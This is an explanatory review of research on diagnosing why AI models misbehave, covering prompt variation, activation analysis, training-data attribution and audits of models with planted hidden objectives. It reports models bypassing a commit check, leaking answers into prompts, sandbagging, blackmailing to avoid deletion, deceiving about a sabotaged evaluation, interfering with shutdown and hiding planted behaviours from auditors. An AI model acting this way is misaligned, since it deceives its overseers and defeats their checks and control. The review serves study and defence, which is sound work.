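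A chain of thought isn't a reliable account of why a model acted, because it may leave out what drove the choice or give several conflicting reasons. It is mainly useful for suggesting explanations that investigators wouldn't otherwise have considered, such as the prompt injection. For this reason, some safety researchers want models' reasoning to stay readable even if automatic monitors can work without it. Even if a monitor could correctly answer every yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour, investigators would still have to work out which questions to ask.

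In one of the six environments, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has to set up a type checker that runs before every commit (a saved change to the code). A type checker finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data. Kimi must then commit one small file, but the existing code is full of type errors, so the checker blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix the errors or break its instructions by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

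Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would take a lot of work, and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. This suggests laziness, meaning a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. If so, fewer type errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. Alternatively, Kimi may have believed that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. In that case, it should sometimes have given this answer when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the preference for less effort is real.

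Tests like these take many repeats. To show that a change had halved a rate of 13%, an investigator would need about 165 rollouts of each version for the difference to reach two standard errors.

It is harder to establish whether Kimi knew the user would object. A model that knows it has done something unwanted might cover it up, so the researchers let Kimi choose between a narrow later review, which would miss a workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. If Kimi were hiding its workarounds, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using one than after honestly fixing every error. The researchers saw no such difference.

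This result is weak evidence of innocence, because there are other reasons why Kimi might not have hidden anything. It might have recognised the situation as a test, misunderstood what the two reviews would cover, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal one. The effect on the odds that Kimi knew is

odds after the test = odds before × P(no concealment, if it knew) / P(no concealment, if it didn't know).

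Suppose a model that didn't know would never conceal anything. If a model that knew would conceal its workaround 80% of the time, seeing no concealment multiplies the odds that the model knew by 0.2. If it would do so only 20% of the time, the factor is 0.8, so the odds change little. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the model misunderstands the options every time. A better check is to run the same test on a model trained to conceal things. If that model chooses the narrow review and Kimi doesn't, Kimi's result is stronger evidence.

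Other models have concealed what they did. In Anthropic's recent simulations of agents at work, some agents altered records and hid a code change. That is better evidence of knowledge than a workaround is, but Anthropic was looking for settings where failures would do harm, so these cases don't show how common concealment is.

### Resampling from a chosen point

A long rollout may contain hundreds of steps, and reading them often doesn't reveal which ones mattered. To find out, an investigator can cut the record at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it takes the unwanted action. If it does so in 10% of continuations from just before turn 21 and 80% from just after, something in that turn made the action more likely. If the share rises only once, the investigator can find the turn where it rises by repeatedly halving the range, which takes seven rounds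 for 128 turns.

The method also works on single sentences in a chain of thought. Macar and colleagues used it on a well-known test in which models can blackmail a person who is about to have them deleted. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed the person, even though such sentences look like the obvious explanation.

Aditya and Gerson, who ran several such investigations at the research programme MATS, examined a case in which DeepSeek R1 was deceptive about a sabotaged evaluation. They traced the deception to R1 staying consistent with what it appeared to have done earlier, in a part of the record that the researchers had written themselves. No other model they studied behaved this way. According to a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?*, which covers the same case, deception fell from 46.9% to 33% when the researchers resampled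 R1's reasoning without its sentences about identity. If these figures are right, those sentences account for less than a third of the deception. The rest could come from the same motive expressed in different words, or from something else.

### Several reasons at once

R1's deception had one main explanation, but Kimi K2.5's actions had several. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi to improve an email to investors and make the request for funding as compelling as possible. The company's files included a legal review showing that a government security agency in Myanmar supplied 73% of revenue and used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi disclosed these concerns in the email in 65% of rollouts.

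The researchers then changed the scenario in various ways:

| Version of the scenario | Rollouts with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Routine material in place of the surveillance content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several major factors removed together | About 3% |
| Email addressed to the board | 88% |
| Email addressed to a reporter | 29% |
| Email addressed to a regulator | 23% |
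| Email addressed to landlords | 11% |

The control version, which used routine material, shows that Kimi was responding to the surveillance and doesn't add warnings to every email. Ethical concern had the largest effect, about three times that of any other single factor. Legal risk and investor protection each had an effect of roughly 10 percentage points. The company's own interests made almost no difference.

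Kimi disclosed the surveillance far less often to a regulator, who could act on it, than to the company's board, so ethics can't be the whole explanation. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters. Confidentiality might also explain part of the pattern, since a board, unlike a reporter, is entitled to read an internal legal review. Testing that would require a recipient with money at stake but no right to see the document, and the investors nearly fit that description.

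Kimi's explanations of its own actions were little help. It endorsed many motives at once, and the ethical motive had the largest effect but wasn't the one it cited most often.

The case also complicates the definition of misalignment. In some rollouts, Kimi noted that it had been told to make the pitch compelling and decided that it couldn't do so ethically. It knew what the user wanted and did something else, but many people would approve. In other rollouts, Kimi recognised the same problem, reasoned that disclosure was a decision for the company's leaders, and wrote the pitch without the disclosure. If the label depended only on the user's wishes, the second response would count as the better one.

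### What a changed prompt can hide

The surveillance case also shows why changing one factor at a time can mislead. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original scenario, but in a version that already lacked several other factors, the same change reduced the disclosure rate from 18% to 13%. Testing the country only in the original scenario would have made it seem irrelevant.

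This happens when one reason is enough by itself. Suppose two reasons would each lead a model to act 90% of the time, independently of each other. With both present, it acts in

1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99%

of rollouts. Removing either reason lowers the rate to 90%, so each seems to be worth only nine points. Removing both lowers it to zero.

Some changes leave relevant information behind. If an investigator deletes a paragraph about human rights but leaves in a client's name, the model may infer the deleted content from the name. The behaviour could then continue, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that human rights had nothing to do with it.

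Other changes have effects beyond the one the investigator wants to test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured these side effects by cutting models' reasoning at 240 points and adding one sentence before asking for an action. A neutral sentence that named no action still changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. A sentence supporting the model's current choice raised the average probability of that choice from 0.757 to 0.989. If an investigator inserts a meaningful sentence and the action changes in 12% of cases, most of those changes may come from inserting any sentence, whatever it says. Models were more likely to change their choice when they were less sure of it, so the right baseline also depends on where the investigator cuts the reasoning.

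In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general, and it received practice problems to check its progress. It often put the answers to those problems in the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers took this as evidence of poor judgement, because the model behaved well once it thought about the problem. But the repeated question may have had the side effect of signalling that someone was checking, and a model that cheats only when it expects to get away with it would also have stopped.

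### When a clearer instruction removes the behaviour

The shutdown case described earlier presents the same difficulty. Models stopped interfering once the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure whether finishing their mathematics problems took priority over that instruction.

Confusion is the simplest explanation, but the clearer prompt also made the order firmer. A model with a weak tendency to avoid shutdown might obey a firm order but resist a vague one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a tendency that overrides clear instructions, but weaker evidence against a mild one.

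*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes tests that separate such explanations more cleanly. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with shutdown less often than its predecessor did. It may have become less inclined to preserve itself, or less inclined to interfere with anything that people have set up. The difference matters when the next threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. An investigator can compare how often the model interferes when doing so would change the outcome and when it wouldn't. The rates should differ only if the model is trying to preserve itself. The investigator can also test whether self-preservation has any special role by adding or removing the threat to the model and keeping everything else the same. This comparison is needed because a sufficiently contrived setting can push a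 model into almost any behaviour.

Two careful sets of experiments on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reached very different conclusions. In the test, o3 answers arithmetic questions after reading in documentation that a model scoring above 50% won't be deployed and will have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. Sometimes o3 gives wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

One group suspected that o3 had read the warning as a hint that its user wanted a low score. They rewrote the parts that might give this impression, without telling the model to do its best. In a separate experiment, they left the warning in place and added a note to the file's change history saying that the developers had meant to hide the threshold from the model. Each change eliminated the sandbagging. The group had designed both changes for DeepSeek R1 and used them on o3 unaltered, so they hadn't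 just tried changes until one worked.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the 2025 paper that reported o3's sandbagging, takes the opposite approach and changes the consequences of a high score. Across various wordings of the prompt, o3 sandbagged when a high score meant it would not be deployed or would lose knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. If the warning had merely confused o3, the unrelated warnings should have confused it too. Members of the other group replied that the original prompt mentioned deployment, so only a warning about deployment would clash with it. They accepted that further data answered this objection, because the pattern also appeared with prompts that didn't mention deployment.

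One of the 2025 paper's researchers also doubted that eliminating the behaviour proved much, since some combination of changes will stop almost any misbehaviour. This is a serious problem for forensics in general, because even a model with a bad motive will behave well in many settings, and a determined sceptic can always find one. The reply was that a change counts as evidence only if it targets confusion and affects nothing else. The two sides ended up closer than they had first appeared. The first group withdrew its claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and the 2025 paper had claimed only that confusion couldn't explain all of it. The experiments on consequences support that narrower claim.

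### Twelve factors at once

Case studies like these can't show how strongly models respond to incentives in general, because researchers choose them for being strange. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore ran a factorial study, in which software varied many features at once, setting each at random and independently of the others. They tested 23 language models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples.

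The environments offered chances for what the study calls unsanctioned behaviour, such as an office assistant suppressing a message that recommends its own replacement, or a spam filter hiding a security alert about AI. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid calling this misalignment because other explanations often fit. They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they changed what the model could gain or lose by misbehaving if it had goals of its own:

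- whether the prompt gave the model a goal
- whether people in the scenario had conflicting aims
- whether the model faced a threat such as replacement
- whether people would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning was supposedly private

The six non-strategic factors included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

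The study describes the results with a logistic regression. If b sets the starting rate and c₁ to c₁₂ are the effects of the factors, the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)).

This is easier to read as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

P / (1 − P) = e^b × e^c₁ × … × e^c₁₂.

Each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called its odds ratio. Goal instructions and goal conflict each had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time, its odds are 1 to 19. Adding both factors multiplies those odds by 2.25, raising the rate to about 11%.

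An odds ratio of 2 takes a rate from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. Odds ratios are useful because they show a rise from 1% to 5% as a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. But readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates, and the two are close only when the behaviour is rare. At a starting rate of 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises the rate to 60%, which is only 1.2 times as high.

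Changes in odds also help to compare case studies. Removing the ethical content from Kimi K2.5's files divided the odds of disclosure by about 3.4. The effect was much larger in the blackmail test, where Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction that told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Blackmail fell from 86% to 18% of runs, which divides the odds by 28. Prompts like this are one reason to doubt the most alarming demonstrations, though the model still blackmailed someone in nearly a fifth of the runs without the instruction.

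### What "half strategic" means

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. (Six of the 23 models gave too little data for an estimate.) To calculate it, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the equation with different sets of factors and measured how much each set improved the fit over an equation with none. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

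(A − B + C) / 2C.

The strategic factors contribute A if they go into the equation first. If they go in last, they contribute C − B, which is what the other factors left unexplained. The formula is the mean of these two contributions divided by the total, C.

The result depends on which factors the researchers chose. Suppose A and B are both 50 and C is 100, so that the share is one half. If the study had left out a non-strategic factor worth 25, B would be 25 and C would be 75, and the share would be

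(50 − 25 + 75) / 150 = two thirds.

The model's behaviour would be exactly the same either way. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain-language account of the study, acknowledges that the split is somewhat arbitrary for this reason. The changes also differed in strength. Goal conflicts and threats often ran to several paragraphs, while the clues about whether an action would work tended to be subtle, so a small effect from those clues may mean only that the models overlooked them.

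The effects of individual factors are more informative than the split. Where goal instructions and goal conflict had a large effect, they raised unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases, as we would expect if the models were goal-directed. Oversight had a less consistent effect, and it made little difference whether misbehaving would achieve anything. That is some evidence against the models choosing actions for their results, since such choices should depend heavily on whether the actions work. The models may respond more to a dramatic conflict in the story than to the consequences of their actions.

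Even goal conflict can have an innocent effect. The recent Claude models reacted especially strongly to it, but much of this reaction came from one scenario, in which an employee asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the employee for clarification first when there was one. The study counted this as unsanctioned because the email didn't go out in time, though a cautious human assistant might do the same.

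The random design also makes the comparison between factors fairer. In many studies, researchers start with a scenario that threatens the model, see no misbehaviour, and adjust the wording until some appears. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they tuned the wording with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their scenarios to get any misbehaviour, but they tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. This doesn't make the scenarios typical of real use, and some models showed signs of recognising that they were in a test.

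The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are. This lets it estimate average effects from a huge number of runs, but it could miss a factor that matters only when others are absent. The country was such a factor for Kimi K2.5. Case studies are better at finding factors like this.

UK AISI interprets the results as evidence that earlier alarming cases partly reflected genuine misalignment. The full paper draws a more cautious conclusion, which seems right. The study shows that incentives change behaviour, but a goal conflict could have this effect either because the model is pursuing its own goal or because the conflict draws its attention to an opportunity. Many alarming cases have turned out to have ordinary explanations, but confusion alone wouldn't make so many models misbehave more when they have a goal that people oppose.

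### Do models have motives?

Some evidence suggests that strategies become more common as models improve. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in the share of strategic behaviour between less and more capable models, although the more capable ones seemed more sensitive to goal conflict. These findings needn't contradict each other, because reinforcement learning directly rewards successful hacks, giving stronger models ample opportunity to learn when hacking succeeds, whereas training doesn't normally reward suppressing an office message.

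A learned strategy can still be narrow. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, and instructions do little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappears when the model plays against a human. A habit that ignored context would have continued, so the model has learned some distinction between a puzzle with no opponent and a game that a person could lose.

Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, has suggested that there might be no single answer to what a model "really" wanted. A model may hold different beliefs at different points in a text, or one part of the network may drive an action while another represents it as wrong. An experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking is consistent with this. The model had read a file containing a secret number. According to the comment on *Why did my model do that?*, it called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked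 it as a continuation of its own rollout, but never when they asked about the same act in the third person. Kimi may have been making excuses, or its judgement may simply depend on whose action it seems to be judging. In either case, asking a model whether it knew that an action was wrong can produce opposite answers, depending on how the question is framed.

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that weak causal tests and unclear concepts have led researchers to read too much into such behaviour. It proposes levels of evidence and a checklist for claims about it. Model forensics partly avoids the problem because it requires only that a supposed motive help to explain what a model does in many contexts. By this standard, "laziness" is a fair description of Kimi K2 Thinking because it correctly predicted fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix.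 The description would be better if it also correctly predicted shortcuts in unrelated work, such as summarising a long document, where a shortcut would only save effort.

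## What can a model's internals and training data reveal about the cause?

Changing a prompt can show which parts of a situation affect a model's behaviour, but not what happens inside the network or which training examples taught the behaviour. Investigators need the model's weights to study the network, and the training data as well to find those examples.

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers compute the output from these activations. If the network represents a request as harmful, for instance, the activations must contain that information. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers. If a is a list of activations and d is a direction of length one, the dot product a · d measures how strongly the direction is present.

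It is easy to claim too much from such a measurement. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A feature is present | Its direction is active while the model works on the task |
| The feature goes with the behaviour | It is more active when the model misbehaves than when it doesn't |
| The feature affects the output | Strengthening or weakening it changes how often the model misbehaves |
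| The behaviour came from certain training data | A copy trained without those data misbehaves less |

### Which internal features matter?

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. Because it uses so few at once, many of the directions match a recognisable subject or tone. Researchers call the directions features or latents, and OpenAI typically uses an autoencoder with two million of them.

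OpenAI first used features to compare a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers selected the features whose activity had changed most and tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. This comparison requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and it can lead researchers to the wrong features. For example, fine-tuning on bad medical advice will probably strengthen features for medicine in general as well as any that make the advice bad.

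Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a way for OpenAI to choose candidates using only the misbehaving model:

1. Take a prompt that sometimes leads to the behaviour, and pair a completion that shows it with one that doesn't.
2. For each feature, estimate how much less likely each completion would be if the feature were at its average level.
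3. Subtract the estimate for the good completion from the estimate for the bad one, and average the result over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs.
4. Steer with each of the 100 features that have the largest difference, and have another model grade the new completions.

The second step would be far too slow if the researchers had to run the model again for each of two million features, so they use an approximation. Let L be the total loss on a completion, a the activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. Setting the feature to its average level raises the loss by about

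δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss on the bad completion by 0.3. Then δ is 0.9, so without the feature this completion would be about e^0.9, or 2.5, times less likely. If each unit lowers the loss on the good completion by 0.1, δ for that completion is 0.3, and the difference between the two δ values is 0.6. Both completions follow the same prompt, so (a − ā) · d is the same for both, and the whole difference comes from the gradients.

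A feature scores highly only if it is both active and influential. The gradient alone would also pick out inactive features that could have produced the completion.

The approximation assumes that each unit of the feature has the same effect, which is often false. If a feature has already made a completion almost certain, a small change in the feature has almost no effect, so δ is close to zero even though removing the feature completely might change the answer. Steering can show that a candidate doesn't matter, but it can't recover an important feature that never reached the top 100.

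Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and become misaligned in unrelated areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. From 35 pairs of completions, the method picked out features associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the researchers collected 148 pairs for it. In both cases, features chosen by attribution were more likely to steer the behaviour up or down than features chosen by change in activity, and their average effect was larger.

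The same feature had the largest effect of any candidate in both studies. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% in the first and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Two apparently unrelated faults may therefore share a mechanism, though not necessarily an origin. However, a strong push towards provocation might make any model worse in several ways at once. Subtracting a feature from the misbehaving model is better evidence about a particular fault, because it tests whether that model was relying on the feature.

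Evidence of this kind also becomes less useful if developers train a model against it, because the training may remove the signal without removing the behaviour.

### The traces that fine-tuning leaves

Comparing a model before and after training can reveal what the training was about, if it was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned models. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave a method for baking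 a cake.

An AI agent received these results and also asked the models up to five questions. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent correctly described the fine-tuning in detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The traces are this clear because the training examples all resemble each other. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that had shifted with the original model's values. The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents and, in two of three models, fell on ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of each,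 the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. General chat training left little or no trace.

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on thousands of examples of it. A natural behaviour is more likely to come from a small bias in training that covers many tasks, and its trace is mixed with everything else the model learned.

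Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data makes its trace harder to detect with some methods than with others. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model most often favours. This method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. In models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without any hint about what to look for. The method needs only the models' output scores, not their activations.

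A comparison can also find a real difference that has nothing to do with the problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman: one used a sparse autoencoder, and the other used a language model to compare the outputs. Both missed the assumption and reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect. The same methods found undocumented differences between a preview version of Gemini and the stable release.

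Comparing a model's internals before and after training is most useful for suggesting what to test, particularly when nobody knows what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that such a comparison could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April 2025 update reached the public, although this is conjecture. It also notes that Anthropic used these comparisons to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned during training to recognise tests.

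### From a behaviour back to its examples

OpenAI could search its fine-tuning data for "goblin", but most unwanted behaviours have no keyword to search for. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) examines one such behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and several intermediate versions. The study is especially valuable because nobody had planted the fault.

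The fault arose during direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example contains a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, OLMo complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request included an instruction about form. For instance, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor unless the user asked for no more than 50 words.

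To trace this change, Xiao and Aranguri expressed both the behaviour and each training example as a direction in the activations of the model as it was before DPO:

b = activations for the new model's answer − activations for the old model's answer, averaged over 150 prompts

x = activations for the accepted answer − activations for the rejected answer.

They then ranked all 378,000 examples by cosine similarity,

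(b · x) / (‖b‖ × ‖x‖),

which is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The highest score was 0.59. At the top were requests for crude or explicit material, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. At the bottom were similar requests with the labels the other way round, so the data had been teaching both lessons.

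A high rank shows only that an example resembles the behaviour. To find out whether the examples caused the behaviour, the researchers edited the data, repeated the DPO stage and tested the new models on 120 separate prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked examples | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those examples | 78% |
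| Remove the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Removing the examples is the best test of whether they caused the harmful answers. Swapping their labels had a larger effect, but it also adds 30,000 examples that teach the model to refuse, which would probably reduce harmful answers even if the original examples had never caused any. Removing four models' data also removes much other material. The remaining 37% of the harmful answers may come from lower-ranked examples or from something other than the DPO data.

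Two other rankings, one based on gradients and one on a language model's judgement of toxicity, did better when the researchers removed only a few examples. The activation method did better when they removed 30,000, and it cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two. The paper version of the study gives the last figure in the table as 85%. In it, the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the method on supervised fine-tuning or on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

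The effects of reinforcement learning may be much harder to trace. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first through a short fine-tuning and then through bonus rewards early in reinforcement learning. Standard attribution methods compare the gradient from each piece of training with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". They picked out the responsible rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well.

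This is because the training software compares several rollouts on the same prompt and makes no update when all their rewards are equal. The bonuses made the rewards unequal, which produced larger gradients. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning, but not the rollouts that taught it the word. When Nautiyal analysed rollouts one at a time, the results changed from one training run to the next, and even between two batches of text from the same model.

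Retraining gave much clearer evidence. In a closely matched earlier experiment, leaving out the rewarded rollouts reduced the use of "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts made no difference. This is one researcher's work on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but anyone claiming to have traced a behaviour to particular rollouts should at least check whether gradient size explains the result.

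Some behaviours may not come from a small set of training examples. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was so widespread in the preference data that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the dataset.

### How often do audits find the right answer?

Researchers measure how often their methods are right by auditing models with planted faults, where the right answer is known. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, taught a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only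 send the model prompts, didn't.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes how the company gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were essential to success. The agents may do less well on a new case, because Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing them.

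*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a single model can. It uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The models were also trained not to disclose their planted behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

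The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave the agent one additional tool at a time. Three of these tools prompt the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer. The "scaffolded" versions use a second model to generate many varied prompts.

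| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the tool. The easiest models to diagnose had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. The average success rate across tools for this group was 51.3%. The hardest had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and their average was 22.2%. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble.

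Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two scaffolded prompting tools.

Often a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. For example, one planted behaviour was to write code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made the diagnosis worse because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

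The benchmark has other weaknesses as a guide to diagnosis. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen versions of the benchmark's models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour, although Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed the behaviours in the Llama models behind the success rates above. More importantly, their agent had to discover what a model does, whereas people investigating an incident usually know that already and want to know why.

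Much of the difficulty comes from models hiding what they have learned. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly, but five is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

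Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing explanations in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They used software to look for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts, edit the prompt and run the model again to see whether the behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the effect of each edit. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone, although all three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models.

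In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error because some parameter names were misleading. A tool's description of the activations mentioned a random number between "min" and "max", which helped Claude predict that renaming the parameters would fix the error. In other cases the output was irrelevant or misleading. It usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The behaviours were mostly simple, so the tools might be more useful for investigating elaborate deception. For now, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as "suggestive evidence".

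### Training a model to report on itself

A model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, but training can improve it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter (a small set of additional weights) to make any of the copies describe its own behaviour. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. Investigators can then attach the adapter to a new model derived from Llama 3.3 70B.

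On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the older tools that use activations. The 53% and 44% figures come from an earlier edition of the benchmark. In the revised results, scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their planted behaviour correctly at least once. They also described behaviours they didn't have, so a single report is limited evidence. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of reports mentioned something like this, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't. One such report therefore raises the odds of deliberate underperformance by a factor of only about 2.1.

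The adapter is better at finding symptoms than their common cause. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a reconstruction of the model from Marks and colleagues' audit. The reconstructed model had 52 habits that all served to please reward models. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never the objective behind them. That may be because the adapter's training had taught each copy to report only one behaviour.

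A model's internals may help show which of its self-reports to trust. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained models on a decision task, and some began to report their learned preferences accurately without being trained to report anything. It then used attribution to identify which parts of the network contributed to the decisions and which to the reports, and found significantly more overlap in the accurate models. An investigator can use this test without knowing the right answer, but so far it has worked only in a restricted setting.

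Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour, which is a more practical kind of report. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers, even though their training included no examples with hints. An investigator can check such a prediction by removing the hint and running the prompt again.

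## What must be monitored and recorded so that a cause can be found?

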